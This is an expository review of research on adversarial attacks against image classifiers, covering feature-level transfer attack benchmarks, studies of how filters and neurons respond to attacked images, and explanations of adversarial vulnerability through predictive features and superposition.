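Several later attacks keep FIA's weighted loss but compute the weights differently. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes these variants:

- RPA masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels.
- NAA is a neuron attribution attack. It divides the network's output among the neurons of a middle layer by adding up their contributions along a path of images. DANAA uses a curved path.
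- BFA computes weights from the images that an iterative attack produces on its way. It uses them to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other networks are likely to share, and it treats positive and negative weights separately.

Unlike most attacks, P2FA changes the activations before the pixels. It alters the activations directly several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the altered activations.

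The surrogate is ResNet-50, and the success rates on six of the benchmark's networks are:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| ILA | 98.7% | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% | 32.1% | 40.0% |
| NAA | 84.7% | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 39.0% | 40.3% |
| FIA | 98.0% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% | 41.1% |
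| FMAA | 98.3% | 80.1% | 55.8% | 18.0% | 52.7% | 42.5% |
| DANAA | 96.8% | 86.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% | 51.6% | 43.4% |
| RPA | 95.1% | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% | 62.1% | 45.0% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| BFA | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |

(The benchmark's published averages for most of these feature attacks don't match its results for the individual networks, so the individual results are a safer guide.)

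FIA does much worse in the benchmark than in its own paper. In the paper, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, FIA had an 85.3% success rate on Inception-v3, compared with 57.2% for MI-FGSM. In the benchmark, the gain is less than 3 points, and on ViT FIA does worse than MI-FGSM. The surrogate, the chosen layer and the code all differ, and the benchmark doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

Feature momentum raises FIA's success rate on Inception-v3 by about 16 points. RPA, which masks patches instead of scattered pixels, raises it by 36 points. Both FIA and RPA get their weights by averaging gradients over masked images, so how an attack masks the image seems to matter more than whether it reuses earlier weights. This may be because removing scattered pixels adds fine noise but leaves every part of the object visible, while removing patches tests whether the network can recognize the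 object with a whole part missing.

### Whether networks share their important features

BFA and P2FA choose activations using ResNet-50 alone, yet they also fool VGG-16 on more than 90% of images and Inception-v3 on about 84%. The features they suppress in ResNet-50 must overlap with features that these other convolutional networks depend on. The overlap is weaker for ViT, which BFA fools on 52.7% of images. But Swin, another transformer, is almost as easy to fool as Inception-v3, so the use of attention instead of convolutional filters doesn't fully explain the difference.

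However, an attack can transfer well without targeting chosen features. The flatness attack MEF beats BFA on every unseen network and every defence in the benchmark. OPS, which computes gradients over randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image, reaches 90.6% on ViT. Success rates alone therefore can't show that an attack has found the features networks share, because attacks that don't target such features do at least as well.

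Results on the adversarially trained network give little support for a universal set of important features. The best feature attack in the table beats MI-FGSM by only about 4 points on this network. The network's important features may differ from those of ResNet-50, or they may be similar but harder to disturb.

The Activation Attack provides a stricter test, because to produce a chosen label in both networks, the same change must move the image toward that label in each, as well as disrupt the correct one. The attack transferred well between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, but hardly at all on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Together, the results suggest that convolutional networks use much of the same evidence for an image's correct label but are much less alike in how they arrange the alternatives. A more direct test would match channels between two networks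 and measure whether an attack that lowers a channel's activation in one also lowers its counterpart's in the other.

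## What filters respond to in attacked images

Researchers can see what an attack does inside a network by comparing how its filters respond to clean and attacked images.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) is the main study of what filters respond to in attacked images. Yinpeng Dong also led the work on MI-FGSM. Earlier researchers had found filters in deep layers that fire mainly for recognisable objects or parts of objects, and had called them detectors. Dong, Su and colleagues tested whether these filters still behave like detectors on attacked images. They use "neuron" to mean a filter together with its whole feature map.

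### Half a million attacked images

The team took ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and made ten attacked versions of each, aimed at the ten labels that the networks considered least likely. For each target label, the attack searched for the image x* that minimises

λ · d(x, x*) + ℓ₁(x*) + ℓ₂(x*) + ℓ₃(x*)

Here d is the L2 distance from the original image x, and λ is the weight on that distance. The other three terms are the losses of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for the target label. The attack used Adam for 10 to 20 iterations with a step size of 5. Adam includes a form of momentum, but the attack was not MI-FGSM.

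The three networks gave the correct label for at most 0.32% of the attacked images. Dong, Su and colleagues then studied the filters of the same networks, so their results describe white-box attacks, not transfer.

For each neuron, the researchers collected the 1% of images that activated it most, 500 real and 5,000 attacked. Their main example is neuron 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16. The real images that activated it most showed bird heads, while the attacked ones showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Attacked images of real birds did not make it fire. The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-18.

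### Two similarity scores

To test whether neuron 147 was typical, Dong, Su and colleagues compared three lists for every neuron in the convolutional layers. The first, p, gives the share of each label among the real images that activate the neuron most strongly. The other two, q and q̃, cover the attacked images that activate it most strongly. The list q gives the share of each original label, which describes what the image shows, and q̃ gives the share of each target label.

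They compared the lists with a cosine similarity that gives partial credit for related labels:

CS₁ = pᵀCq / (√(pᵀCp) · √(qᵀCq))

CS₂ = pᵀCq̃ / (√(pᵀCp) · √(q̃ᵀCq̃))

The matrix C holds the relatedness of every pair of labels, exp(−d²/2), where d is the number of steps between them in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. CS₁ is high if the neuron follows what the images show. CS₂ is high if it follows the label that the attacker wanted. For a neuron whose strongest real images are all birds, and with only the two unrelated labels "bird" and "car", the scores would be:

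| Strongest attacked images | CS₁ (content) | CS₂ (target label) |
|---|---|---|
| All show birds, with "car" as the target | 1 | 0 |
| All show cars, with "bird" as the target | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A mixture of images can make both scores fairly high, as the last row shows, although Dong, Su and colleagues write that both cannot be high at once.

They plotted the scores against a third number, LC = pᵀCp, meant to measure how consistently a neuron responds to a high-level concept. LC equals 1 if the real images that activate the neuron most strongly all have the same label, and it falls as they spread over more labels. As a check, five volunteers judged 2,000 pairs of neurons by the images that activated them most strongly, and each volunteer agreed with the LC ranking on 84 to 89% of the pairs.

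As LC rose, CS₁ fell and CS₂ rose. The team concluded that the neurons with the clearest high-level meanings activate according to the target label, not what is in the picture.

CS₁ falls partly because of how it is calculated. The images that most strongly activate a neuron with a low LC come from many different classes. If the attacked images that most strongly activate it are just as varied, the two sets will look alike whatever the neuron detects. The rise in CS₂ is better evidence, since this effect would make CS₂ fall too.

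LC also mixes two properties: how few labels a neuron responds to and how closely related those labels are. With the matrix C that the team used, relatedness adds little to the score. A neuron whose images are half tabby cats and half kitty cats, two steps apart in the tree, scores 0.57, while one split between Persian cats and wolfhounds, four steps apart, scores 0.50. A high LC therefore mostly means that a neuron responds to few labels. An attack aimed at one of those labels is likely to raise the activation of these neurons in particular, whether they detect something abstract or simple.

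### How far the whole representation moves

Dong, Su and colleagues also compared all the activations in the last convolutional layer at once, using two ratios of average distances:

r₁ = (attacked image to real images of its original class) / (real images of that class to each other)

r₂ = (attacked image to real images of its target class) / (real images of the original class to real images of the target class)

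Both ratios should be about 1 for an ordinary image of the original class. The averages for the attacked images were:

| Network | r₁ (original class) | r₂ (target class) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

The attacked images had moved away from their original class and towards the target class. But the two ratios have different denominators, so they can't show which class an attacked image ends up closer to. Suppose real images of one class in VGG-16 are 10 units apart on average, which puts an attacked image 12.6 units from its original class. If images of two different classes are 14 units apart, the attacked image is 10.2 units from the target class and therefore closer to it. If they are 20 units apart, it is 14.6 units from the target class and therefore closer to its original class.

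A further test suggests that the attacked images don't fully resemble the target class. The team fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's usual activations, then calculated how probable each image's activations were for its predicted label. Given a random attacked image and a random clean one, this method rates the attacked one as less typical 82% of the time for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18. So an attacked image of a car may make a bird neuron fire strongly, but the layer as a whole usually doesn't respond as it would to a real bird.

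### Whether the neuron detects birds

Dong, Su and colleagues concluded that such neurons "do not truly detect semantic objects/parts" and only respond to recurring patches that help the network classify the image. Neuron 147 can fire when there is no bird and fail to fire when there is one, so it is not a bird detector if a detector must respond correctly to every possible picture.

That standard is demanding, because a detector can be fooled and still work in ordinary conditions. Steam can set off a smoke alarm, and a plastic bag over it can keep smoke out, but the alarm still detects smoke in normal use. Neuron 147 may detect bird heads in the same sense. It picks them out in photographs, though an attacker who knows the network's weights can fool it.

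The attack also makes the result hard to interpret. The optimiser kept changing each image until the network gave the target label, which the network computes from the activations in its last layers. If neuron 147 supports the label "bird", successful attacks towards "bird" will tend to raise its activation and those away from "bird" will tend to lower it. This would happen whether the neuron detects birds imperfectly or merely follows the label. Another reason for caution is that Sabour and colleagues could steer activations just as well in an untrained CaffeNet.

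An attacked image of a car may also contain faint patterns that really are associated with birds in the training data, even if nobody can see them. Park and colleagues' network learned enough from perturbations fitted to single images to classify clean photographs.

Looking only at each neuron's strongest responses leaves other gaps. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per label, so the 500 strongest real images can include every image from at most ten labels. They reveal little about how the neuron responds to the other 49,500. Only the 5,000 strongest attacked images are counted, and many of the candidates come from attacks that increase the neuron's activation. If attacked bird images still produced half the normal activation, they could all miss the top 1%. The similarity scores use only the labels of the strongest images, so they can't distinguish a neuron that has stopped responding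 from one whose usual images have dropped in the ranking.

In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) took a milder position. They wrote that a neuron "admittedly detects a semantic meaningful concept" in real images, but called it ambiguous because other images can activate it too. They defined its consistency as the probability that an image contains the concept, given that the image activates the neuron. This probability depends on the set of images used, so the same neuron can have high consistency for photographs and low consistency for attacked images.

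They also used a collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and other concepts. A neuron aligns with a concept if the places where it fires match the marked areas well enough. The shares of neurons that aligned with an object or a texture were:

| Network | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Textures, clean | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
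| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

In VGG-16, the share of neurons that matched objects fell by about four fifths, and the share that matched textures by about three quarters. The attack therefore disturbs simple detectors nearly as much as complex ones, which doesn't fit well with the earlier emphasis on high-level concepts. AlexNet, the shallowest of the three networks, changed much less, perhaps because the disturbance had fewer layers in which to grow. Both papers also report that retraining the networks to keep their activations stable under attack made the neurons more consistent.

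### Promotion and suppression

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, describe the same double effect without denying that filters detect things. In their account, a perturbation suppresses evidence for the true label and promotes evidence for the target label. To find out which part of a perturbation does which, they proceed as follows:

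1. Divide the attacked image into small squares of 13 by 13 pixels.
2. Remove the perturbation from one square and leave the rest in place.
3. Measure how much the true label's raw score rises (d₀) and how much the target label's score falls (dₜ).
4. Calculate r = log₂(dₜ/d₀).

If r is above 1, that part of the perturbation affects the target label more than twice as strongly as the true one, and Xu and colleagues call it promotion-dominated. If r is below −1, it is suppression-dominated, and anything in between is balanced. For example, if removing the perturbation from one square raises the score for the true label, "spaniel", by 1 and lowers the score for the target label, "bullfrog", by 4, then r is log₂ 4 = 2, so this part mainly promotes the "bullfrog" label. The team chose the thresholds of 1 and −1 because they make the pictures easy to explain, so the three types are ranges on a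 scale, not separate mechanisms.

In an attack that made a network label a picture of a Japanese spaniel as a bullfrog, the suppression-dominated squares lay on the dog's face. The promotion-dominated squares lay on the regions the network used as evidence for a bullfrog's face. Xu and colleagues located these regions with class activation mapping, which combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a heat map for one label. When they attacked the same picture with "acoustic guitar" and "desktop computer" as targets, the promotion-dominated squares moved.

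In one example, suppressing evidence for the original label alone was a poor way to reach a chosen label. Xu and colleagues started with an attack that made a network label a picture of a flatworm as a knot. When they restricted the attack to the area that mattered most for "flatworm", the perturbation's peak strength had to rise from 0.25 to 1.2 per square. This supports the idea that a targeted attack also has to build up evidence for the new label, often elsewhere in the picture.

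They next looked for the effect in single units of ResNet-152 (again, a unit is a filter with its feature map). They attacked pictures with marked concepts using PGD, an untargeted iterative attack similar to I-FGSM. For each unit, they took the places where it fired in its top 5%. They defined sensitivity as how much these places changed under attack, and interpretability as how well the places in clean pictures overlapped with the marked concepts.

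The most sensitive units were usually more interpretable than the same number of randomly chosen units. The difference was statistically significant in most of the tested combinations of layer and group size, with groups of 10 to 100 units. The link between sensitivity and interpretability was stronger in deep layers, where more units matched objects and parts, than in shallow ones, where colours and textures were more common.

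Differences in layer size make the comparison between layers less clear. A group of 100 units is 39% of the shallowest layer, which has 256, but only 5% of the deepest, which has 2,048, so the deep group is a much more extreme selection. The test also shows only that sensitivity and interpretability are correlated. In preliminary tests, switching off sensitive units that supported the target label made the network somewhat more robust, which is better evidence that such units contribute to the error.

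When an attack made ResNet-152 classify a table lamp as a studio couch, lamp units in the deepest layer responded less and sofa units responded more. In a shallow layer, a unit for the colour orange also responded less. When another attack made the same network classify an airliner as a seashore, airplane units responded less and beach units responded more, but a unit for blue kept firing, perhaps because both sky and sea are blue.

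A sofa unit that fires for a lamp behaves just like neuron 147. Xu and colleagues call the sofa unit a concept detector that an attack has promoted, while Dong, Su and colleagues would call it a "dummy" detector. The two groups report consistent observations, so their dispute is about what "detect" should mean.

### Tracing a panda through ResNet-101

These studies mostly compare one layer or unit at a time. In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for where the responses to a clean image and its attacked version diverge. They developed their tool, AEVis, with the team that won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 competition, and made the attacked images with MI-FGSM.

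For each image, AEVis looks for a "datapath", a small set of feature maps that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. It minimises

(p(x) − p(x; F))² + λ|F|

where p(x) is the full network's prediction, p(x; F) is the prediction using only the feature maps in F, and |F| is the number of maps. The tool then compares the datapaths of the clean image, the attacked image and a normal image of the wrong class, layer by layer.

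One of the competition winners used it on an image of a panda that ResNet-101 had misclassified as a guenon, a kind of monkey. The attacked panda's path began to diverge from the clean panda's at an early layer. A feature map there normally responded to edges between black and white, but it did not respond to the outline of one of the panda's ears. In a later layer, a feature map for round black shapes then did not respond to the ear.

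A feature map for animal eyes fired at a small spot in the top right corner, where the perturbation had made something slightly eye-like. The clean photograph already had a dark strip below that spot, with lighter patches on both sides. Together they resembled a monkey's eye, nose and cheeks, and a later feature map for monkey faces fired there. The perturbation seems to have completed a resemblance that the photograph already partly had. The expert thought one small mistake had led to the next until the label changed.

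This account is plausible, but it covers only one picture, which the expert had picked for study. He inferred the causes from which feature maps contributed most, but did not restore the missing edge response to check whether the label "panda" came back. Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that such clear cases are rare. They looked for a strict pattern in which the attacked image's path moves steadily from the original class to the wrong class over the last eight layers. Across 100 classes, they found it in only 4.2% of comparisons with the most similar image of the wrong class, compared with 1.1% for an older way of extracting datapaths.

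An image can have more than one good datapath. Cao and colleagues found two nearly equally good ones for the same picture of a deer, because different feature maps detected the same thing. They reduced this problem by favouring paths that share feature maps, but that preference also builds some similarity into the comparison.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that the randomness can make interpretations "volatile". They rank all the neurons in the last convolutional layer by how strongly an attack affects them, instead of using datapaths. Their ranking therefore doesn't show how the error develops from layer to layer.

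Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, keep the comparison across layers but reduce each layer's response to a single number, so that every image becomes a line. A sudden gap between two lines shows where to look more closely, but it is only a starting point because one number can't preserve all the distances between thousands of activations. Cantareira and colleagues criticise AEVis for giving little guidance on where paths diverge, although their description of it, with dots for each layer, fits the first version better than the 2020 one.

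### Perturbations that look like their target

A perturbation made for a single image usually looks like noise, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that networks represent the world very differently from people. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues dispute this in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*. They argue that a perturbation for one image mostly reflects the peculiarities of that image, while one that pushes many different images towards the same label must contain what the network associates with that label.

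Their method uses 256 random photographs, none of them from the target class, and one further "seed" image:

1. Apply the current perturbation to the seed and to 31 of the photographs.
2. Compute the gradients for the target label, and give the seed as much weight as all the photographs together.
3. Update running averages of the gradient and its square, as Adam does.
4. Try the resulting step forwards and backwards, and keep the direction that makes the target label more probable.
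5. Shrink the perturbation if its overall length exceeds the limit.
6. Repeat until the average probability of the target label reaches 80%.

A second procedure then sharpens the pattern. It feeds the perturbation alone to the network's convolutional layers and averages the final feature maps. It multiplies the perturbation by five wherever this average is high and deletes it everywhere else. The first procedure then resumes, and the sharpening repeats every 50 iterations, up to iteration 300.

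The perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 image, this is a root mean square change of about 6.6 on a 0 to 255 scale, which is similar to ordinary attacks. When amplified for display, the patterns for VGG-16 contained recognisable shapes, such as nails for the label "nail". Changing the seed gave different patterns for the same label. Similar shapes appeared with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, none of which had been adversarially trained.

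Jalwana and colleagues conclude that this "drastically" weakens the claim that networks and people see differently. The patterns show that these networks have learned shapes that people recognise, and that such shapes are enough to produce the label, but not that ordinary attacks work the same way. The method selects for clear pictures because it deletes whatever fails to activate the deep layers, and the team chose the 80% threshold for its visual clarity. The paper presents representative examples and doesn't test whether people can guess the label from the pattern.

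*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), the longer version, adds an attack that uses one perturbation for a whole class of objects, for instance to make a network label every ostrich a zebra. With a perturbation budget of 15, it made VGG-16 assign the chosen wrong label to 80.6% of new images of the source class, averaged over ten pairs of classes. The attack was meant to leave other classes unaffected, but 29.9% of their images also received the target label. Much of the perturbation's effect therefore does not depend on what is in the photograph, as expected if the perturbation acts as a feature of its own.

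When Akhtar and colleagues removed the size limit and let the attack run until it fooled VGG-16 on every test image, the perturbations filled with repeated features of the target class. These features were clearer when the original and target classes looked less alike. This may be because such classes share fewer features that the attack can reuse, so it has to add more of its own.

The length of these unlimited perturbations also depended on the direction of the change. Making MobileNet-V2 classify 95% of school bus images as airships took a perturbation of length 6,587, while the reverse took 3,930. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the network assigns "school bus" to a flat, widely spread region of possible images and "airship" to a more compact one. The lengths may also reflect how varied the photographs are, because a single perturbation has to work on almost all of them.

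### Plain and momentum attacks compared from the inside

In the studies above, the Neuron 147 result came from an Adam-based attack on three networks, the panda result from MI-FGSM, and the result on sensitive units in ResNet-152 from PGD. All of these studies found weaker responses to the original content, and those that examined the wrong label also found stronger responses related to it, so the general effect is probably not specific to one optimiser. These results don't show whether momentum changes the details, and few studies have compared activations under plain and momentum attacks.

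*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) has the most direct comparison. It measures "neural representation distortion", or how far a perturbation shifts a network's internal response to an image. I-FGSM could reduce the surrogate's accuracy to 0% with only a small distortion, while momentum helped maintain the distortion. This agrees with the higher Fréchet Inception Distance that Tao and colleagues measured for MI-FGSM.

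Both results suggest that momentum attacks disturb activations more. But each condenses thousands of activations into one number, so they can't show whether momentum makes different filters fire or makes the same filters fire more strongly. MI-FGSM's perturbations also tend to be longer, which alone could explain the greater disturbance.

*Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) measures the distance between clean and attacked feature maps at chosen layers for FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Its iterative attack can stop as soon as the label changes, so an attack that succeeds early leaves a smaller perturbation. Differences between attacks could therefore reflect when they stopped as well as how they compute each step. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also tracks changes through hidden layers, but for three attacks that don't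 use momentum in the way MI-FGSM does: FGSM, I-FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is designed to find a small perturbation that still changes the label.

The effect of disturbing individual channels can depend greatly on the type of attack. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) let an attack disturb only a few channels at a time in a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With Auto-PGD, disturbing some combinations of only three channels reduced accuracy by more than 90%. With the Carlini and Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's predictions, accuracy dropped substantially only when almost all channels were disturbed.

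Auto-PGD has a momentum term and concentrates its damage in few channels, but this doesn't show that momentum causes the concentration. Auto-PGD is designed to do as much damage as possible within a perturbation budget, while the other two attacks are designed to find small perturbations, which would need to affect more channels to have the same effect.

Dong, Liao and colleagues, who introduced MI-FGSM, compared the directions of successive steps but not the activations those steps produced. A cleaner experiment would compute I-FGSM and MI-FGSM perturbations for the same images on the same surrogate, scale them to equal length, and compare the activations of every channel in both the surrogate and a target network. Without this comparison, we don't know whether MI-FGSM perturbations transfer better because they affect filters that networks share.

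### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Recent studies therefore try to separate these things with a sparse autoencoder. This small extra network converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original from the few nonzero entries. Ideally, each entry in the longer list, called a feature, represents one recognisable thing.

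*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to transformers such as CLIP, which links pictures with text. Users can select a patch in a picture and find other images that activate the same features. Judging a feature by these images has the same weakness as judging neuron 147 by its strongest images, because an attacker may be able to activate the feature with a quite different image.

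*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines how attacks change the features of a 12-layer CLIP transformer. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder to turn each list of 768 activations into 49,152 features. It counts the features above two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.001, to separate changes in the strongest features from changes in weak ones.

The researchers first checked whether the autoencoder worked on attacked images. If it removed the perturbation while rebuilding the transformer's activations, its features couldn't be used to study the attack. They replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones and ran the transformer again. The autoencoder seemed to filter out some of the perturbation, but the transformer still misclassified most attacked images, so the features preserve much of what causes the error. The paper's explanation is that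 features that share neurons interfere with one another.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that only 10 to 15% of the features in deeper layers could steer the model's output. A feature may therefore become much more active in an attacked image yet contribute little to the wrong label. The study used steerable features to defend against typographic attacks, in which a misleading word in the picture changes the model's answer. Such words are visible, so the defence may not work against faint changes to the pixels.

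## Why filters misfire, and what retraining shows

An attack can make neuron 147, which normally responds to bird heads, fire on a photograph of a car. There are two main explanations. The perturbation may contain a faint pattern that correlates with birds in the training data, which the neuron detects but people don't notice. Or the network may store more features than it has neurons, so that small pushes on many unrelated features add up to a false response.

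These explanations predict different things. If perturbations contain predictive patterns, a new network should be able to learn from them, and removing such patterns from the training data should make networks harder to fool. If crowding is the cause, a network with enough room for all its features should resist attacks even with the same training data.

### Patterns that predict labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

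E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation for every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 0.8. The feature helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average is −0.3, so it favors the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage the use of such brittle features. Networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same features, which would explain why perturbations transfer between them.

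To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards new labels, trained a second network on the relabelled images, and tested it on clean ones. Park and colleagues later used this relabelling test on universal patterns. Ilyas and colleagues assigned the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a horse.

They used CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with broader labels. The second network's accuracy was:

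| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random labels, the perturbations can leak a little robust information, so assigning labels by a fixed rule is the stricter test. Under that rule, a network that learned from visible content would label a clean dog as a horse, so the 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, has to come from the perturbations.

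Universal perturbations scored only 23.2% in Park and colleagues' version of the test, so predictive patterns explain them less well than they explain perturbations fitted to one image.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the ResNet-50. Shared brittle features would produce this pattern, but five designs is a small sample, and designs that resemble ResNet-50 could score high on both measures for other reasons.

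### Attacks that teach nothing

Predictive patterns can't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer between networks. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked how common such attacks are. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They then measured how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output and divided this by the typical distance between clean images of the original and the new label. A score of 1 means the perturbation moves the copies' output as far as the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call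 an adversarial bug.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on ResNet-50 networks that scored below 0.1. The images came from CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

Bugs need only a small perturbation. With a perturbation budget of 8, nearly every successful attack on the ordinary network also changed the outputs of its copies.

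Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Images from ordinary attacks kept the attacker's target label 95.1% of the time, compared with only 3.9% for images from attacks built not to transfer. The network usually returned to the correct label for this second group.

However, a high score doesn't prove that a perturbation contains predictive patterns. Copies of a network may share a weakness because they crowd their features together in similar ways.

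### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with 512 channels produces 512 activations at each position in an image, which are the coordinates of a point in 512 dimensions. In research on superposition, a feature is a direction in this space. At most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can store more features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes false responses, called interference, but usually does little harm because most features are absent from most images.

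The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Draw them as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0),  v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and reads a feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, so pushing one feature changes the readings of the other two:

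| Push | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise feature 1 by 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Lower feature 2 by 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Lower feature 3 by 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| All three together | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Suppose a unit fires when its reading of feature 1 rises above 0.15, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. Because the features overlap, the attacker can raise the reading by 0.2, which makes the unit fire. If every feature had its own dimension, the reading could rise by only 0.1, too little to make it fire.

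Larger networks have many more overlaps between features. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, shifting each of them by 0.01 in the right direction raises its reading by 0.1, ten times as much as shifting the feature itself by 0.01. The filter with 27 weights is vulnerable for the same reason.

Features can overlap without causing a wrong label. With three evenly spaced arrows, the strongest feature always has the highest reading, so a network that picks the highest reading makes no mistakes. With four arrows spaced 90 degrees apart, mistakes become possible because the arrows form two opposite pairs, and opposite features cancel. If the strengths are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the readings are 0.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.4, so the second feature has the highest reading although the first is the strongest.

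### Results from toy networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that, as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this work with a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features the network packs in. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks at different levels of feature rarity and attacked each with a single gradient step, a tenth as long as a typical input.

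Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. New networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs became more robust and packed in fewer features. In the toy networks compared in detail, features interfered with one another about twice as much on average in the non-robust network as in the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

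The 2026 version of the study whose CLIP experiments appear in the previous section tests the arrangement directly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. They proved that the best perturbation of a given length for raising class k above class j is

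δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W turns inputs into hidden activations, and w_k and w_j are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. If class i overlaps with w_k − w_j, the attack changes the inputs for class i too, even though they have nothing to do with either label.

The perturbations found by PGD, the iterative attack, matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That is weak evidence by itself, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and PGD follows gradients. Two other results are stronger evidence. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between networks with different random starts rose from 5% when the inputs were independent to 33% when they came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes and forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

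In these toy networks, then, superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples. The researchers changed it and vulnerability followed.

### Results from image classifiers

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet count a real network's features or change how much they overlap without changing anything else. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

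Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network discard detail. Simpler activations would be easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

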